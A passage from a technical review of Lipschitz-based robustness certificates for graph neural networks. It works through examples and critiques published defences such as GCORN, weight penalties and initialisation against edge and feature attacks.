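Both papers describe ‖X‖ as a spectral norm, which causes a problem in the proofs because ReLU can increase the spectral norm of a difference, although it never increases its Euclidean length. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm 1.41, and ReLU turns it into a matrix with spectral norm 1.62. The derivation above avoids this problem by using Euclidean length for X and H. The two norms are equal when there is only one feature.

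The papers also differ in what ε measures. Abbahaddou and colleagues apply it to the normalised matrix Â. Ennadir and colleagues define it on the adjacency matrix A but use it in the GCN proof as a limit on the change in Â. The two changes can differ considerably. If an attacker links a target that has two neighbours to two isolated nodes, A changes by √2, or about 1.41, in spectral norm, while Â changes by about 0.80 in the example below.

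For a two-layer GIN, Ennadir and colleagues replace the factor 2 with 2‖A₁‖₂ + ε, where A₁ is GIN's propagation matrix. On a graph with a 100-neighbour node, ‖A₁‖₂ is at least 11, so the factor for one added edge is at least 23. They infer that the GCN is more robust to edge changes than GIN.

A looser bound for GIN does not show that it is less robust than GCN, and the paper's experiments give that claim little support. The defended GCN and GIN had almost the same accuracy on clean data. After a projected gradient descent attack changed 10% of the edges, the GCN classified 73.4% of test papers correctly on Cora and 62.2% on Citeseer, while GIN classified 79.9% and 70.0% correctly. These results do not prove that GIN is more robust either, because the attack would have favoured GIN if it was computed on a GCN.

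### Testing the bound on two false edges

In the worked example where two added edges flip a GCN's prediction, the target and its two true neighbours have feature +1, and the attacker links the target to two isolated nodes with feature −1. The single layer has weight 1, so its feature Lipschitz constant is at most 1, yet the output falls from 0.698 to −0.150 without any change in the features.

The new edges alter these entries of Â:

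| Entry of Â | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own weight | 0.333 | 0.200 | −0.133 |
| Target and each true neighbour | 0.183 | 0.141 | −0.041 |
| Target and each false neighbour | 0 | 0.316 | +0.316 |
| Each false neighbour's own weight | 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 |

The spectral norm of ΔÂ is 0.801. For one layer the bound is ‖ΔÂ‖₂·‖X‖·‖W‖₂, and its value depends on which rows of X it includes. ΔÂ has nonzero entries only for the target and its four neighbours, so the other rows cannot affect the change. The features of these five nodes, each +1 or −1, have norm √5, which gives a bound of 1.79. Including every node in a graph of Cora's size, also with features of +1 or −1, increases ‖X‖ to √2,708 and the bound to 41.7.

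Even the 1.79 limits the combined movement of all outputs, which is 1.43 here. A sharper bound considers only the target v. For one layer it is

‖W‖₂ · Σᵤ |ΔÂᵥᵤ| · ‖Xᵤ‖

In the example, this bound equals 0.848, exactly the amount by which the output falls. No attack on the same edges could do more damage with features between −1 and 1. A tighter bound could not have certified this prediction, because the attack changes it. Halving the weight would not help either, because it would halve both the output and the bound.

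With two layers the sharper bound is

‖W₀‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂ · Σᵤ [ |ΔÂ|Â + Â′|ΔÂ| ]ᵥᵤ · ‖Xᵤ‖

where |ΔÂ| contains the absolute values of the entries. The next table gives results for weight norms of 1 and no ReLU, assuming that the true neighbours' other neighbours have feature +1 and degree 10, counting the self-edge. For the two-layer bound from affected nodes, the calculation uses the hidden vectors of the same five nodes.

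| | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the attack | 0.698 | 0.628 |
| Output after the attack | −0.150 | 0.148 |
| Actual change | 0.848 | 0.480 |
| Bound for the target alone | 0.848 | 1.51 |
| Spectral bound, affected nodes | 1.79 | 3.55 |
| Spectral bound, all nodes | 41.7 | 83.4 |

The two-layer network withstands these particular edges because the isolated nodes take in some of the target's positive feature before they influence the target. Even the sharpest bound in the table, 1.51, cannot certify this because it is larger than the original output. The bound is loose because it adds the layers' effects as if they all pushed in the same direction.

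### Why one edge can be a large change

The GCN's degree weighting gives a large weight to an edge between two nodes with few edges. Adding the edge also reduces all the existing weights at both nodes. For example, when an isolated node gains an edge, its self-loop weight falls from 1 to 1/2.

The following values show the effect of adding one edge between two nodes that share no neighbours, when both nodes and all their neighbours have the same degree.

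| Edges at each node before the attack, counting the self-edge | ‖ΔÂ‖₂ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.010 |

Joining two isolated nodes thus changes Â by as much as the spectral norm of Â. For nodes with more edges, the change is roughly 1 divided by the degree. In the Cora-sized example above, the certificate covered changes of up to 0.012. One added edge stays below that only if both endpoints have about 83 edges or more, but the average paper in Cora has about four.

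GraphSAGE's plain average also moves further at low-degree nodes. If no neighbour's feature vector is longer than R, adding k neighbours to a node that has d moves the average by at most

2kR / (d + k)

One false neighbour can move the neighbour mean by as much as R when the target's degree d is 1, 0.4R when d is 4 and 0.02R when d is 99. Multiplying this shift by ‖W₂‖₂ gives a bound on the change in a one-layer GraphSAGE's logits. The bound depends on the target's degree and not on the size of the graph, but keeping it small for low-degree nodes would require a small W₂, so the model would make less use of the neighbours.

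### Why the bound grows with the graph

The whole-graph bound grows with ‖X‖, the norm of the feature matrix. If every node has a feature vector of length 1, ‖X‖ is the square root of the number of nodes, so a graph with 100 times as many nodes has a bound 10 times as large. Abbahaddou and colleagues interpret this growth as evidence that larger graphs are less robust because they contain more possible targets.

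That interpretation fits an attacker whose budget is a spectral norm, since this norm does not depend directly on the number of edges changed. Suppose a graph of 2,500 nodes consists of 500 copies of the example's five-node group, and each true neighbour also has eight edges to true neighbours in other groups. Attacking every group requires 1,000 new edges, but ‖ΔÂ‖₂ is still 0.801 because the changes affect separate sets of nodes. The outputs of all nodes together move by about 32, against a bound of 40. On this graph, the growth in the bound reflects damage that such an attacker can do.

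For an attacker who can add only two edges, the growth in the bound is mostly an artefact. Adding distant nodes to the graph does not increase the damage to the target, and the sharper bound leaves them out. Comparing a spectral budget with the number of edited edges is misleading. Abbahaddou and colleagues say that when nodes have no features, their graph distance matches edit distance, which counts added and removed edges. But the spectral norm of the change in A is 1 for one added edge, 1 for 1,000 added edges that share no nodes, and √1,000, about 32, for 1,000 added edges at the same node. Edit distance is 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the other two.

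### A distance that follows message passing

Another approach is to replace the matrix norm with a distance designed for GNNs. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares graphs through the trees that message passing creates. Each tree has a node at its root, that node's neighbours on the next level, and their neighbours on the level below. The same node can appear several times in a tree.

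To compare two trees, one adds the distance between the roots' features to the lowest total cost of matching the subtrees below them:

distance(T, T′) = ‖x − x′‖ + w · (lowest cost of matching the subtrees)

The distance between two matched subtrees is computed by the same rule, and w sets the weight of each level. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank ones with a feature of zero make up the difference. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total distance that can be achieved by matching all their trees. Finding such matchings is a form of optimal transport, the problem of moving one set of quantities onto another over the smallest total distance.

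Chuang and Jegelka proved that a GIN's outputs for two graphs differ by at most the tree mover's distance between the graphs, with suitable level weights, times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the GIN's learned functions. This bound depends on how much the graphs' computation trees differ, including the features of the nodes that the changed edges connect, and no longer depends on graph size through ‖X‖.

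In the two-edge example, the tree distance gives a tighter bound for a single node than the spectral bound does. Take one GIN layer with ε = 0 and weights of 1. The target's output is its own feature plus its neighbours' features, which is 3 before the attack and 1 afterwards. The tree comparison matches each false neighbour, with feature −1, to a blank with feature 0, which adds 1 to the distance. The two false neighbours give a distance of 2, equal to the change in the output. The spectral bound is √2·√3, or 2.45, if it uses only the target and the false neighbours, and about 74 if it uses every node in a graph of Cora's size.

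The result also certifies that the prediction is safe against the addition of any two neighbours with features between −1 and 1, because they cannot lower the output from 3 to below 1. The distance is unaffected by changes that make no difference to the model. For example, replacing one neighbour with another that has the same features and surroundings changes A but not the target's tree.

The theorem has limits as a defence for node classifiers. Chuang and Jegelka developed it for predictions about whole graphs, and the matching with blanks suits GIN's sums better than the averages in GCN and GraphSAGE. A distance suited to a plain average would instead compare the share of neighbours that have each feature. In the example, half of the target's neighbourhood changes from +1 to −1, which gives a distance of 1 and matches the fall in the average from 1 to 0. A better distance can leave out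 irrelevant nodes and give an accurate bound, but it is still large when half a neighbourhood is replaced. Any valid bound for the GCN in the example has to allow for the flip.

### Constants that researchers assume

Some theoretical arguments assume an edge Lipschitz constant without calculating it. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSynGNN*, describe a GNN that trains on graphs whose edges another network has altered. They assume a constant Lₑ such that changing the propagation matrix by Δ moves the model's node representations by at most Lₑ·‖Δ‖₂. If the loss has Lipschitz constant C and no alteration exceeds ρ, then

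worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + C · Lₑ · ρ

Fu and colleagues conclude that training to reduce the worst-case loss also controls Lₑ, but the inequality does not imply this. A small right-hand side guarantees a low worst-case loss. However, the loss can also be low when Lₑ is very large, for instance if the representations move a long way in directions that do not affect the classification.

The assumption that the Lipschitz constant is finite is also weak. With fixed weights, features and nodes, there are finitely many possible graphs, so every model with finite outputs has a finite constant for edge flips. The bound can rule out an attack only if the constant is small enough.

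Fu and colleagues propose estimating sensitivity as the change in the representations divided by ‖Δ‖₂, but they give no measured value with the formula. Such a ratio gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the one-layer GCN example, the ratio for the target's output is 0.848/0.801, or 1.06. The whole-graph bound for a graph of Cora's size uses a constant of 52.

Their robustness experiments test random noise. After randomly deleting 5% of the edges in a protein network and adding another 5%, they report a relative drop in classification performance of 2.05% for AdvSynGNN and 7.95% for a GCN. These results do not determine the constant, which must also cover the most damaging edge changes.

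In the same paper, Fu and colleagues also report spectral norms of 1.27, 1.43 and 1.51 for the symmetrically normalised matrices of three graphs with little homophily. But for an undirected graph this norm cannot exceed 1, as the previous section explained, and Ennadir and colleagues rely on this limit. Directed edges or a different normalisation could explain the values. If so, the derivation for two layers would have to use the actual norms, and the factor 2 would become ‖Â‖₂ + ‖Â′‖₂, or about 3 if both norms were 1.5.

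Attackers do not need to know the Lipschitz constant. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents an attack designed for GNNs that use language-model features. The attack adds new nodes with chosen text and edges before training. It starts with random candidates, keeps the most promising, and combines and alters them over several generations. It ranks candidates by querying the model to see how much each one disrupts its predictions, then adding a measure of the candidate's influence in the graph.

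The edge bound could cover such an attack if the new nodes were treated as isolated nodes already in the graph, much like the false neighbours in the example. But Ma and colleagues study poisoning, which changes the trained weights, and an edge constant for the original weights does not cover that.

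## Controlling the weights: penalties, orthonormal matrices and projections

The product of a GCN's weight norms, ‖W₀‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂, appears in the bounds for both feature changes and edge changes, so reducing it lowers both bounds for any graph. Researchers have tried to reduce it by adding a penalty to the training loss, making the weight matrices nearly orthonormal, projecting the weights back into an allowed set after each update, and starting training from smaller weights.

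A low product of weight norms does not by itself make a network robust, because dividing all the weights by the same number lowers the product without changing any predictions. A useful method has to increase the margins relative to the product. It should also do better than weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that adds almost no computation.

### Weight decay as a baseline

Weight decay adds the squares of all the weights to the loss:

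training loss + (λ/2) · (‖W₀‖_F² + ‖W₁‖_F²)

Here ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In gradient descent with step size η, the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, in addition to the ordinary update.

Weight decay is close to a Lipschitz penalty. Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest of them, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two weight matrices, the product of the spectral norms is therefore at most half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms, so weight decay also limits the Lipschitz bound. But it does not account for how the stretching is spread over directions. A matrix with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 and one with 4, 0, 0 and 0 both have a Frobenius norm of 4, although the second has twice the spectral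 norm.

The spectral-norm and Frobenius-norm penalties can be compared directly in a GCN without the ReLU, whose two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W = W₀W₁. Among all pairs of matrices with product W, the smallest product of spectral norms is W's largest singular value, and the smallest value of half the sum of squared Frobenius norms is the sum of W's singular values. With two classes, only the difference between W's two columns affects the prediction, so W needs just one nonzero singular value and the two penalties are equal. With Cora's seven classes, W has at most seven nonzero singular values, so the sum is at most seven times the largest.

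Carefully tuned weight decay is thus a serious competitor, but the usual setting is a poor test of it. Kipf and Welling applied weight decay only to the first layer of their GCN. Halving W₀ and doubling W₁ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the network's outputs or the product of its weight norms. A "standard GCN" trained with weight decay may therefore have had nothing to keep its Lipschitz bound small.

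### Penalising the Lipschitz bound

The most direct method adds a Lipschitz bound to the loss. *Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks* (Jia, Zou and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT and uses them as penalties during training.

If the bound is the product of the weight norms, the training objective for a two-layer GCN is

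training loss + λ · ‖W₀‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂

The derivative of ‖W‖₂ with respect to W is uvᵀ, where v is the direction that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv. Each gradient step on this norm therefore shrinks W only along its most stretched direction, while weight decay shrinks all directions by the same factor. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose finds u and v. This takes little computation because the weight matrices are small and their size does not depend on the number of nodes.

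For GraphSAGE, a penalty of this kind can also make the model rely more on a node's own features. In the bound for one layer on the star with nine leaves, ‖W₂‖₂, the norm of the neighbours' weights, is multiplied by 3. The penalty therefore weighs three times as heavily on those weights as on the node's own, and training will tend to favour the node's own features. As the earlier one-layer example showed, that can protect a node against false links. A gain against edge attacks could thus come from this shift, even if the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant stayed the same. Where the neighbours carry most of the information, the same shift would reduce accuracy.

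Jia and colleagues' penalty may apply to the input gradient, the derivative of the output or loss with respect to the features, rather than to a product of norms. *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it among methods that regularise this gradient. A penalty on derivatives at the training features would resemble Jia and Zhang's measure and share its weakness, which is that the slope may be steeper at other feature values.

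Jia and colleagues report in their abstract that GNNs trained with the penalty were more accurate under random noise, and that adding the penalty to existing defences made them consistently better against adversarial attacks. They do not claim there that the penalty alone stops an adversarial attack. The abstract also gives no numbers, does not report results for the GCN and GraphSAGE separately, and does not mention weight decay.

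Accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Suppose a paper's margin depends on its own features through a weight vector of length 2, and noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to each of Cora's 1,433 features. The effects of the noise on the margin mostly cancel across features, so the margin typically moves by about 1. The noise vector has a length of about 19, and an attacker who could choose any change of that length could move the margin by about 38.

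The gain for existing defences is more relevant, but it has several possible explanations. Any penalty that keeps a model from overfitting its few labelled nodes might help a defence, and weight decay does that too. Showing that the Lipschitz bound matters would require adding tuned weight decay to the same defences and comparing the results.

### Orthonormal weights

Abbahaddou and colleagues control the norms through the architecture. Their Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN) is a GCN that replaces each weight matrix with a nearly orthonormal one. An orthonormal matrix W has perpendicular columns of length 1, so WᵀW = I and every singular value is 1.

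GCORN first divides W by its spectral norm, which brings all the singular values down to 1 or less. It then repeats the update

Ŵ ← Ŵ (I + ½Q + ⅜Q² + …), where Q = I − ŴᵀŴ

Q measures how far Ŵ is from orthonormal, and the series stops after a chosen number of terms. With only the first correction term, the update changes each singular value s to

s(3 − s²)/2

and leaves the directions alone. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. One that starts at 0.1 grows more slowly, to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.47. A few iterations therefore need not produce an orthonormal matrix. They do guarantee that no singular value exceeds 1, so the GCN's Lipschitz bound for feature changes is at most 1 at every point in training.

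Training computes gradients through these iterations and updates the original matrix W, while the GNN uses Ŵ. Abbahaddou and colleagues chose this approach because, in their experiments, methods that impose the constraint more directly could reduce accuracy and were hard to tune.

They report that the computation grows with the cube of the embedding dimension, does not depend on the size of the graph, and usually needs few terms and few iterations. For a first layer of 1,433 by 16, as in Kipf and Welling's model for Cora, one iteration takes about 0.7 million multiplications, while multiplying the full feature matrix by W₀ takes about 62 million. After training, one can store the final Ŵ and skip the iterations. The computation for GNNGuard, a defence that reduces the weight of suspicious edges, grows with the number of edges. For GNN-SVD, which filters the adjacency matrix through a low-rank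 approximation, it grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

Fixing the bound at 1 rules out rescaling, so training has to find larger margins instead. It also keeps the logits small. In the earlier example of 20-word papers and a network without biases, the margin could not exceed 0.95 with L = 3. With L = 1 the limit is 0.32, or odds of 1.4 to 1. The slope of the two-class training loss is then between 0.42 and 0.58 for every paper, so papers that are already safely classified influence training nearly as much as those near the boundary. Multiplying the logits by a fixed number inside the loss would correct this without changing any prediction.

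### Expected robustness

Most work on attacks asks whether any change within the budget can alter a prediction. Abbahaddou and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call expected robustness. They define a model's vulnerability as the probability that a randomly altered input within the budget moves the output by more than a threshold τ:

P( ‖f(A′, X′) − f(A, X)‖ > τ )

A low probability means high expected robustness. For node classification, they interpret the threshold as the number of nodes an attack must affect to count as a success. Their theorems measure how far the logits move, so smaller weights automatically improve the measured robustness. Rescaling the weights would not affect a measure that counts changed predictions.

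To estimate the vulnerability, they draw random feature changes and count how many change the model's output by more than the threshold. They draw the size r of each change, up to the budget ε, with a density proportional to r^(K−1), where K is the number of features, and then draw a random change of that size. With 1,433 features, half of the draws fall within 0.05% of the largest permitted size, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability of the models they compared on Cora and ogbn-arxiv.

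The measure suits accidental errors, such as faulty measurements, and can serve as a check that does not depend on a particular attack. But a model can score almost perfectly on it and still be easy to attack. Suppose a model's output depends on just one direction among 1,433, with slope 1, and the budget is a ball of radius 1. A random point in the ball changes the output by a root-mean-square amount of only about 0.03, and the chance of a change greater than 0.2 is less than one in a trillion. An attacker who follows the sensitive direction can still change the output by 1.

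Abbahaddou and colleagues state in a lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness, since the worst inputs also lie inside the ball. The example contradicts this for the random-sampling version of the definition, because the failures can make up a negligible share of the ball and still include every input the attacker would choose. Their Lipschitz bound does cover the worst case, because it holds for every feature change in the ball before they convert it into a probability.

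### GCORN under feature attacks

For feature attacks, Abbahaddou and colleagues compared GCORN with an undefended GCN, three defences that change the message passing or hidden vectors, and Parseval regularisation. Like GCORN, Parseval regularisation pushes the weights towards orthonormality, but it does so through the training procedure instead of an iterative step in each forward pass. They repeated each experiment ten times.

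The attacks were Gaussian noise at two strengths, white-box projected gradient descent (PGD) with a perturbation rate of 15%, and a feature-based version of Nettack on 40 target nodes. GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and attack setting. The table gives the percentage of nodes that each of three models classified correctly under the stronger noise and under PGD. CS is a co-authorship network of computer scientists.

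| Dataset | GCN, noise | Parseval, noise | GCORN, noise | GCN, PGD | Parseval, PGD | GCORN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 38.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| PubMed | 60.1 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| CS | 69.9 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

Without an attack, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, so GCORN seems to recover much of the accuracy lost to attacks on Cora.

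Rescaling cannot explain the gains, since it does not affect accuracy under attack. The noise results also show that GCORN did more than make the attacker's gradients unreliable, since noise uses no gradients. GCORN must therefore have learned a different function, and a higher ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is a plausible reason for the gains. Confirming this would require more than accuracies, either the margin distributions and Lipschitz bounds of both trained models or the certified radii that follow from them.

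Most of the benefit appears to come from near-orthonormal weights in general rather than GCORN's particular algorithm. Averaged over the five datasets, Parseval regularisation raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks by 6.6 percentage points, and GCORN raised it by 9.1. The comparison does not include a GCN whose weight decay was tuned for accuracy under attack, so it does not show how much of the 9.1-point gain requires orthonormality.

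The results also provide little evidence about strong attacks. On all five datasets, the undefended GCN lost more accuracy to the stronger random noise than to projected gradient descent, even though projected gradient descent had access to the model's weights. The two had different budgets, which may explain the difference, but a white-box attack is not a demanding test at a budget where it does less harm than noise. On ogbn-arxiv, the undefended GCN still had 67.5% accuracy under the attack, so a defence had hardly any damage to prevent.

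Under Nettack, GCORN correctly classified 77.5% of the targeted nodes on Citeseer, against 55.8% for the GCN. On PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, other defences beat GCORN by about one point. With 40 targets, one node changes the accuracy of a single run by 2.5 points, so these one-point gaps are weak evidence that the other defences are better.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also certified predictions on Cora by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the features and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, it is statistically guaranteed that no attack within a certain number of added and deleted features (the radius) can change the result. GCORN had higher certified accuracy than the GCN at every radius tested. The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of GCORN, but they are better evidence than the noise tests because they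 cover every attack within the radius.

### GCORN under edge attacks

In another set of tests, the attacks changed 10% of the edges. GCORN had the highest accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Under Metattack, it classified 77.3% of the nodes correctly on Cora and 73.7% on Citeseer, compared with 73.0% and 63.2% for the GCN. On PubMed it reached 71.8%, above the GCN's 60.7% but below GNNGuard's 84.8%. In one case GCORN did slightly worse than the undefended GCN, scoring 78.1% against 79.4% on PubMed under an attack that randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them.

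The Lipschitz bound does not cover poisoning, so it does not explain the gains under Metattack. Constrained weights may fit misleading edges less closely, in which case other forms of regularisation could have a similar effect. Metattack also computes its changes on a surrogate GCN. An adaptive attacker would instead train a GCORN surrogate, which is possible because every step of the orthonormalisation is differentiable.

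### Projecting the weights onto a constraint

A penalty discourages a large Lipschitz constant but does not rule it out. Juvina and colleagues instead treat the limit as a constraint:

minimise the training loss, subject to Lipschitz constant ≤ c

Their algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on one block of weights, such as a layer. If the new weights violate the constraint, the algorithm projects them onto the nearest weights that satisfy it. Updating one block at a time makes the projection easier. When one matrix is fixed, a bound on the product of two norms restricts the other matrix to a convex set, which has a unique point nearest to any given weights. The set of permitted pairs is not convex when both matrices can vary.

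For a single matrix with the constraint ‖W‖₂ ≤ c, the projection replaces every singular value above c with c. The table compares this with the other operations for a matrix with singular values 3, 1.2 and 0.4.

| Operation | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shrinking by weight decay until the largest is 1.5 | 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Projection with c = 1.5 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.4 |
| GCORN's rescaling and one iteration | 1, 0.57, 0.20 |
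| GCORN's rescaling and many iterations | 1, 1, 1 |

The shrinking in the first row only rescales the weights, so it would not change any prediction by itself. Weight decay can improve the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant only through the ordinary training steps taken alongside it. Projection immediately changes the relative strengths of different directions. It interferes less than orthonormalisation because it does not strengthen directions that training has left weak, which may correspond to words that do not help identify a paper's topic.

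Layers that treat the node and its neighbours separately are harder to project. In the linear layer H W₁ + S H W₂ from the earlier discussion of tight bounds, the norm ‖W₁ + λW₂‖₂ is a convex function of λ. Its largest value over the eigenvalues of S, which is the layer's exact constant, therefore always occurs at the smallest or the largest eigenvalue. The constraint thus consists of two conditions:

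‖W₁ + λ_min W₂‖₂ ≤ c and ‖W₁ + λ_max W₂‖₂ ≤ c

Clipping singular values can satisfy one condition but violate the other. Juvina and colleagues compute their projection with an accelerated iterative algorithm. This adds computation to every update, but only on matrices the size of the weights.

A tight constant matters here because a loose one would rule out useful weights. Suppose that W₁ keeps only the first feature and W₂ only the second, both unchanged, and that the eigenvalues of S lie between −1 and 1. The two norms sum to 2, but the layer's exact constant is 1. With c = 1, constraining the sum would force training to halve these weights, and therefore the margin, even though the layer already satisfies the limit.

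Because the limit holds after every update, one can choose c before training and know what margin a certificate will require. For example, with c = 3, a node needs a margin above 0.85 to cover a feature change of length 0.2. Juvina and colleagues test their method only against attacks that change features but not edges, which is the case the guarantee covers. In their abstract, they describe the constrained model as effective on various datasets but give no accuracies and do not mention weight decay, so the abstract does not show whether the constraint improves the ratio more than a simpler penalty would.

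### Matching the norm to the attack

All of these methods except weight decay control the spectral norm, which suits a perturbation budget measured by Euclidean length. Wen and colleagues show that other norms suit budgets measured in other ways.

A single weight vector w shows why. If an attacker can change a feature vector by up to ε in Euclidean length, the largest possible shift in the output is ε times the Euclidean length of w. If the attacker instead has a maximum-norm limit and can change every feature by up to ε, the largest shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A vector with one weight of 1 and a vector with 100 weights of 0.1 both have Euclidean length 1. With ε = 0.01, the maximum-norm attacker can shift the output by 0.01 for the first vector and by 0.1 for the second.

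Wen and colleagues analyse how much worse a GCN does on attacked test nodes than on attacked training nodes, a difference they call the generalisation gap. Their bound on this gap grows with the limits on the weights and contains the attack through the term

ε · d^max(0, 1/r* − 1/p)

Here d is the number of features and p specifies the norm that limits the weights, with p = 1 for the sum of absolute values and p = 2 for the Frobenius norm. The attack's norm r determines r* through 1/r + 1/r* = 1, so r* is 2 for Euclidean attacks and 1 for maximum-norm attacks. With a Frobenius limit, the factor after ε is 1 for a Euclidean attack and √d for a maximum-norm attack, which is about 38 on Cora and 11 on ogbn-arxiv. Limiting the sum of absolute weights instead removes the √d factor.

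The result therefore depends on the norm used to measure the changes. For Euclidean feature changes, a limit on the Frobenius norm of the weights is enough in Wen and colleagues' theory, which supports using ordinary weight decay. The theory gives no reason to expect a more elaborate penalty to generalise better in this case.

In GCORN, every column of an orthonormal first layer has Euclidean length 1, but with 1,433 features the sum of a column's absolute weights can be anywhere from 1 to 38. Orthonormality alone therefore only loosely limits the effect of a maximum-norm attack. Abbahaddou and colleagues state their theorem for feature attacks in terms of the row sums and column sums of the weights, which the orthonormalisation controls only loosely.

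The choice of norm can change which of two architectures appears more sensitive to feature changes. In the earlier star with nine leaves, now without self-edges, the symmetric propagation matrix D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2) has spectral norm 1, while the neighbour average D⁻¹A has spectral norm 3. If the attacker may instead change every node's features by the same maximum amount, the relevant norm is the largest row sum, which is 3 for the symmetric matrix and 1 for the average. Wen and colleagues' bound uses this row sum, which for the symmetric matrix of a connected graph can be as large as the square root of the ratio of the highest degree to the lowest.

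Their experiments used adversarial training, in which the model trains on features that an attack has already altered, and added λ times the sum of the absolute first-layer weights to the loss. They trained two-layer GCNs for 600 iterations on six datasets, with attacks that changed each feature value by up to 0.016. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack was smaller with λ between 0.05 and 0.15 than without the penalty (λ = 0).

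A smaller gap does not necessarily mean greater robustness, because a model that guesses at random on both sets has almost no gap, and a strong penalty can close the gap by lowering training accuracy. The experiment also compared a penalty only with no penalty, so it supports regularisation in general. Testing the theory's more specific claim would require comparing the absolute-value penalty with weight decay at equal clean accuracy.

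### Initial weights and training length

The final weights also depend on the initial weights. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) study whether smaller initial weights and shorter training make GNNs more robust without extra computation.

The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms at the start of training depends on the initialisation scheme. Glorot and Kaiming initialisation, two common schemes, set the spread of the random weights from the dimensions of each matrix. For the GCN that Kipf and Welling used on Cora, with matrices of 1,433 by 16 and 16 by 7, standard estimates for Gaussian random matrices give a product of about 3.1 under Glorot and 3.7 under Kaiming. Orthogonal initialisation gives exactly 1. All-zero weights would give zero, but in a GCN without biases every gradient would also be zero, so the network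 could not train.

Ennadir and colleagues bound the weights after t training steps. They assume gradient descent on a smooth loss whose gradient has Lipschitz constant β, with step size η of at most 1/β, and a local optimum W* towards which training converges. Since the gradient at W* is zero, the gradient at any other point W is at most β‖W − W*‖. One step can therefore increase the distance to W* by at most a factor of 1 + ηβ, which is no more than 2. After t steps,

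‖W_t‖ ≤ 2^t · ‖W_start‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W*‖

Multiplying these limits over the layers gives a Lipschitz bound that increases with the size of the initial weights and the length of training. Ennadir and colleagues infer from this that longer training makes a model more vulnerable.

The bound is too loose to support that inference. After 200 steps, 2^t is about 10^60. Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηβ)^t can replace it, and they describe this factor as roughly linear in t when η is small. But the approximation holds only while tηβ is also small. With ηβ = 0.1 and 200 steps, the factor is about 190 million, whereas the linear formula gives 21.

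The growth with t also comes more from the proof than from the training. The derivation allows every step to move away from the optimum, even though the setup assumes that training converges to it. If training does converge, ‖W_t‖ levels off at ‖W*‖. Where the loss is convex around the optimum, the distance to the optimum never increases at these step sizes, and ‖W_t‖ is at most ‖W_start‖ + 2‖W*‖ for any t. Longer training can still enlarge the weights, because a model that already classifies every training node correctly can lower its loss by scaling up its logits. This scaling also increases the margins, so it doesn't necessarily make the model easier to attack.

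Ennadir and colleagues also conclude that initialisation matters more for edge attacks than for feature attacks, because their edge bound contains the square of the weight product. This does not follow, because the square comes from counting the weight norms twice, as in the edge bound of Abbahaddou and colleagues, which has the same form.

In experiments across several models, datasets and attacks, Ennadir and colleagues report robustness gaps of up to 50% between initialisations, and they state that a suitable choice does not reduce clean accuracy. The 50% gap is the largest they report, not a typical one, but any gap close to it would exceed the gain GCORN achieved in its own tests.

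Smaller initial weights could improve the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. In a two-layer GCN, the training loss depends on W₀ only through the averaged features of the labelled papers and their neighbours. On Cora, with 140 labelled papers and about four neighbours each, that is at most about 700 vectors. Under plain gradient descent without dropout, every change to W₀ is a combination of these vectors, so the weights along at least half of the 1,433 dimensions of the feature space keep their random initial values. Those weights can add to the Lipschitz constant, and an attacker can exploit them, but they contribute nothing to the margins of the training nodes.

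Smaller initial weights and weight decay both reduce this leftover. The labels provide no gradient in those dimensions, so weight decay multiplies the leftover by 1 − ηλ at every step. With ηλ = 0.01, only 13% of it remains after 200 steps. A comparison of initialisations without weight decay may therefore mostly measure the effect of random weights that a standard training recipe would have removed.

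## Controlling the propagation step

Shrinking the weights makes a network less sensitive to both edges and features. Reducing its sensitivity to edges in particular requires changing how the propagation matrix enters the computation. Some researchers restrict which functions of that matrix a layer can compute, while others build layers from equations whose solutions stay close together or conserve energy.

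### Graph filters and frequency response

A GCN layer multiplies by the propagation matrix once. A graph filter combines several powers of a propagation matrix S:

h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + … + h_(K−1)S^(K−1)x

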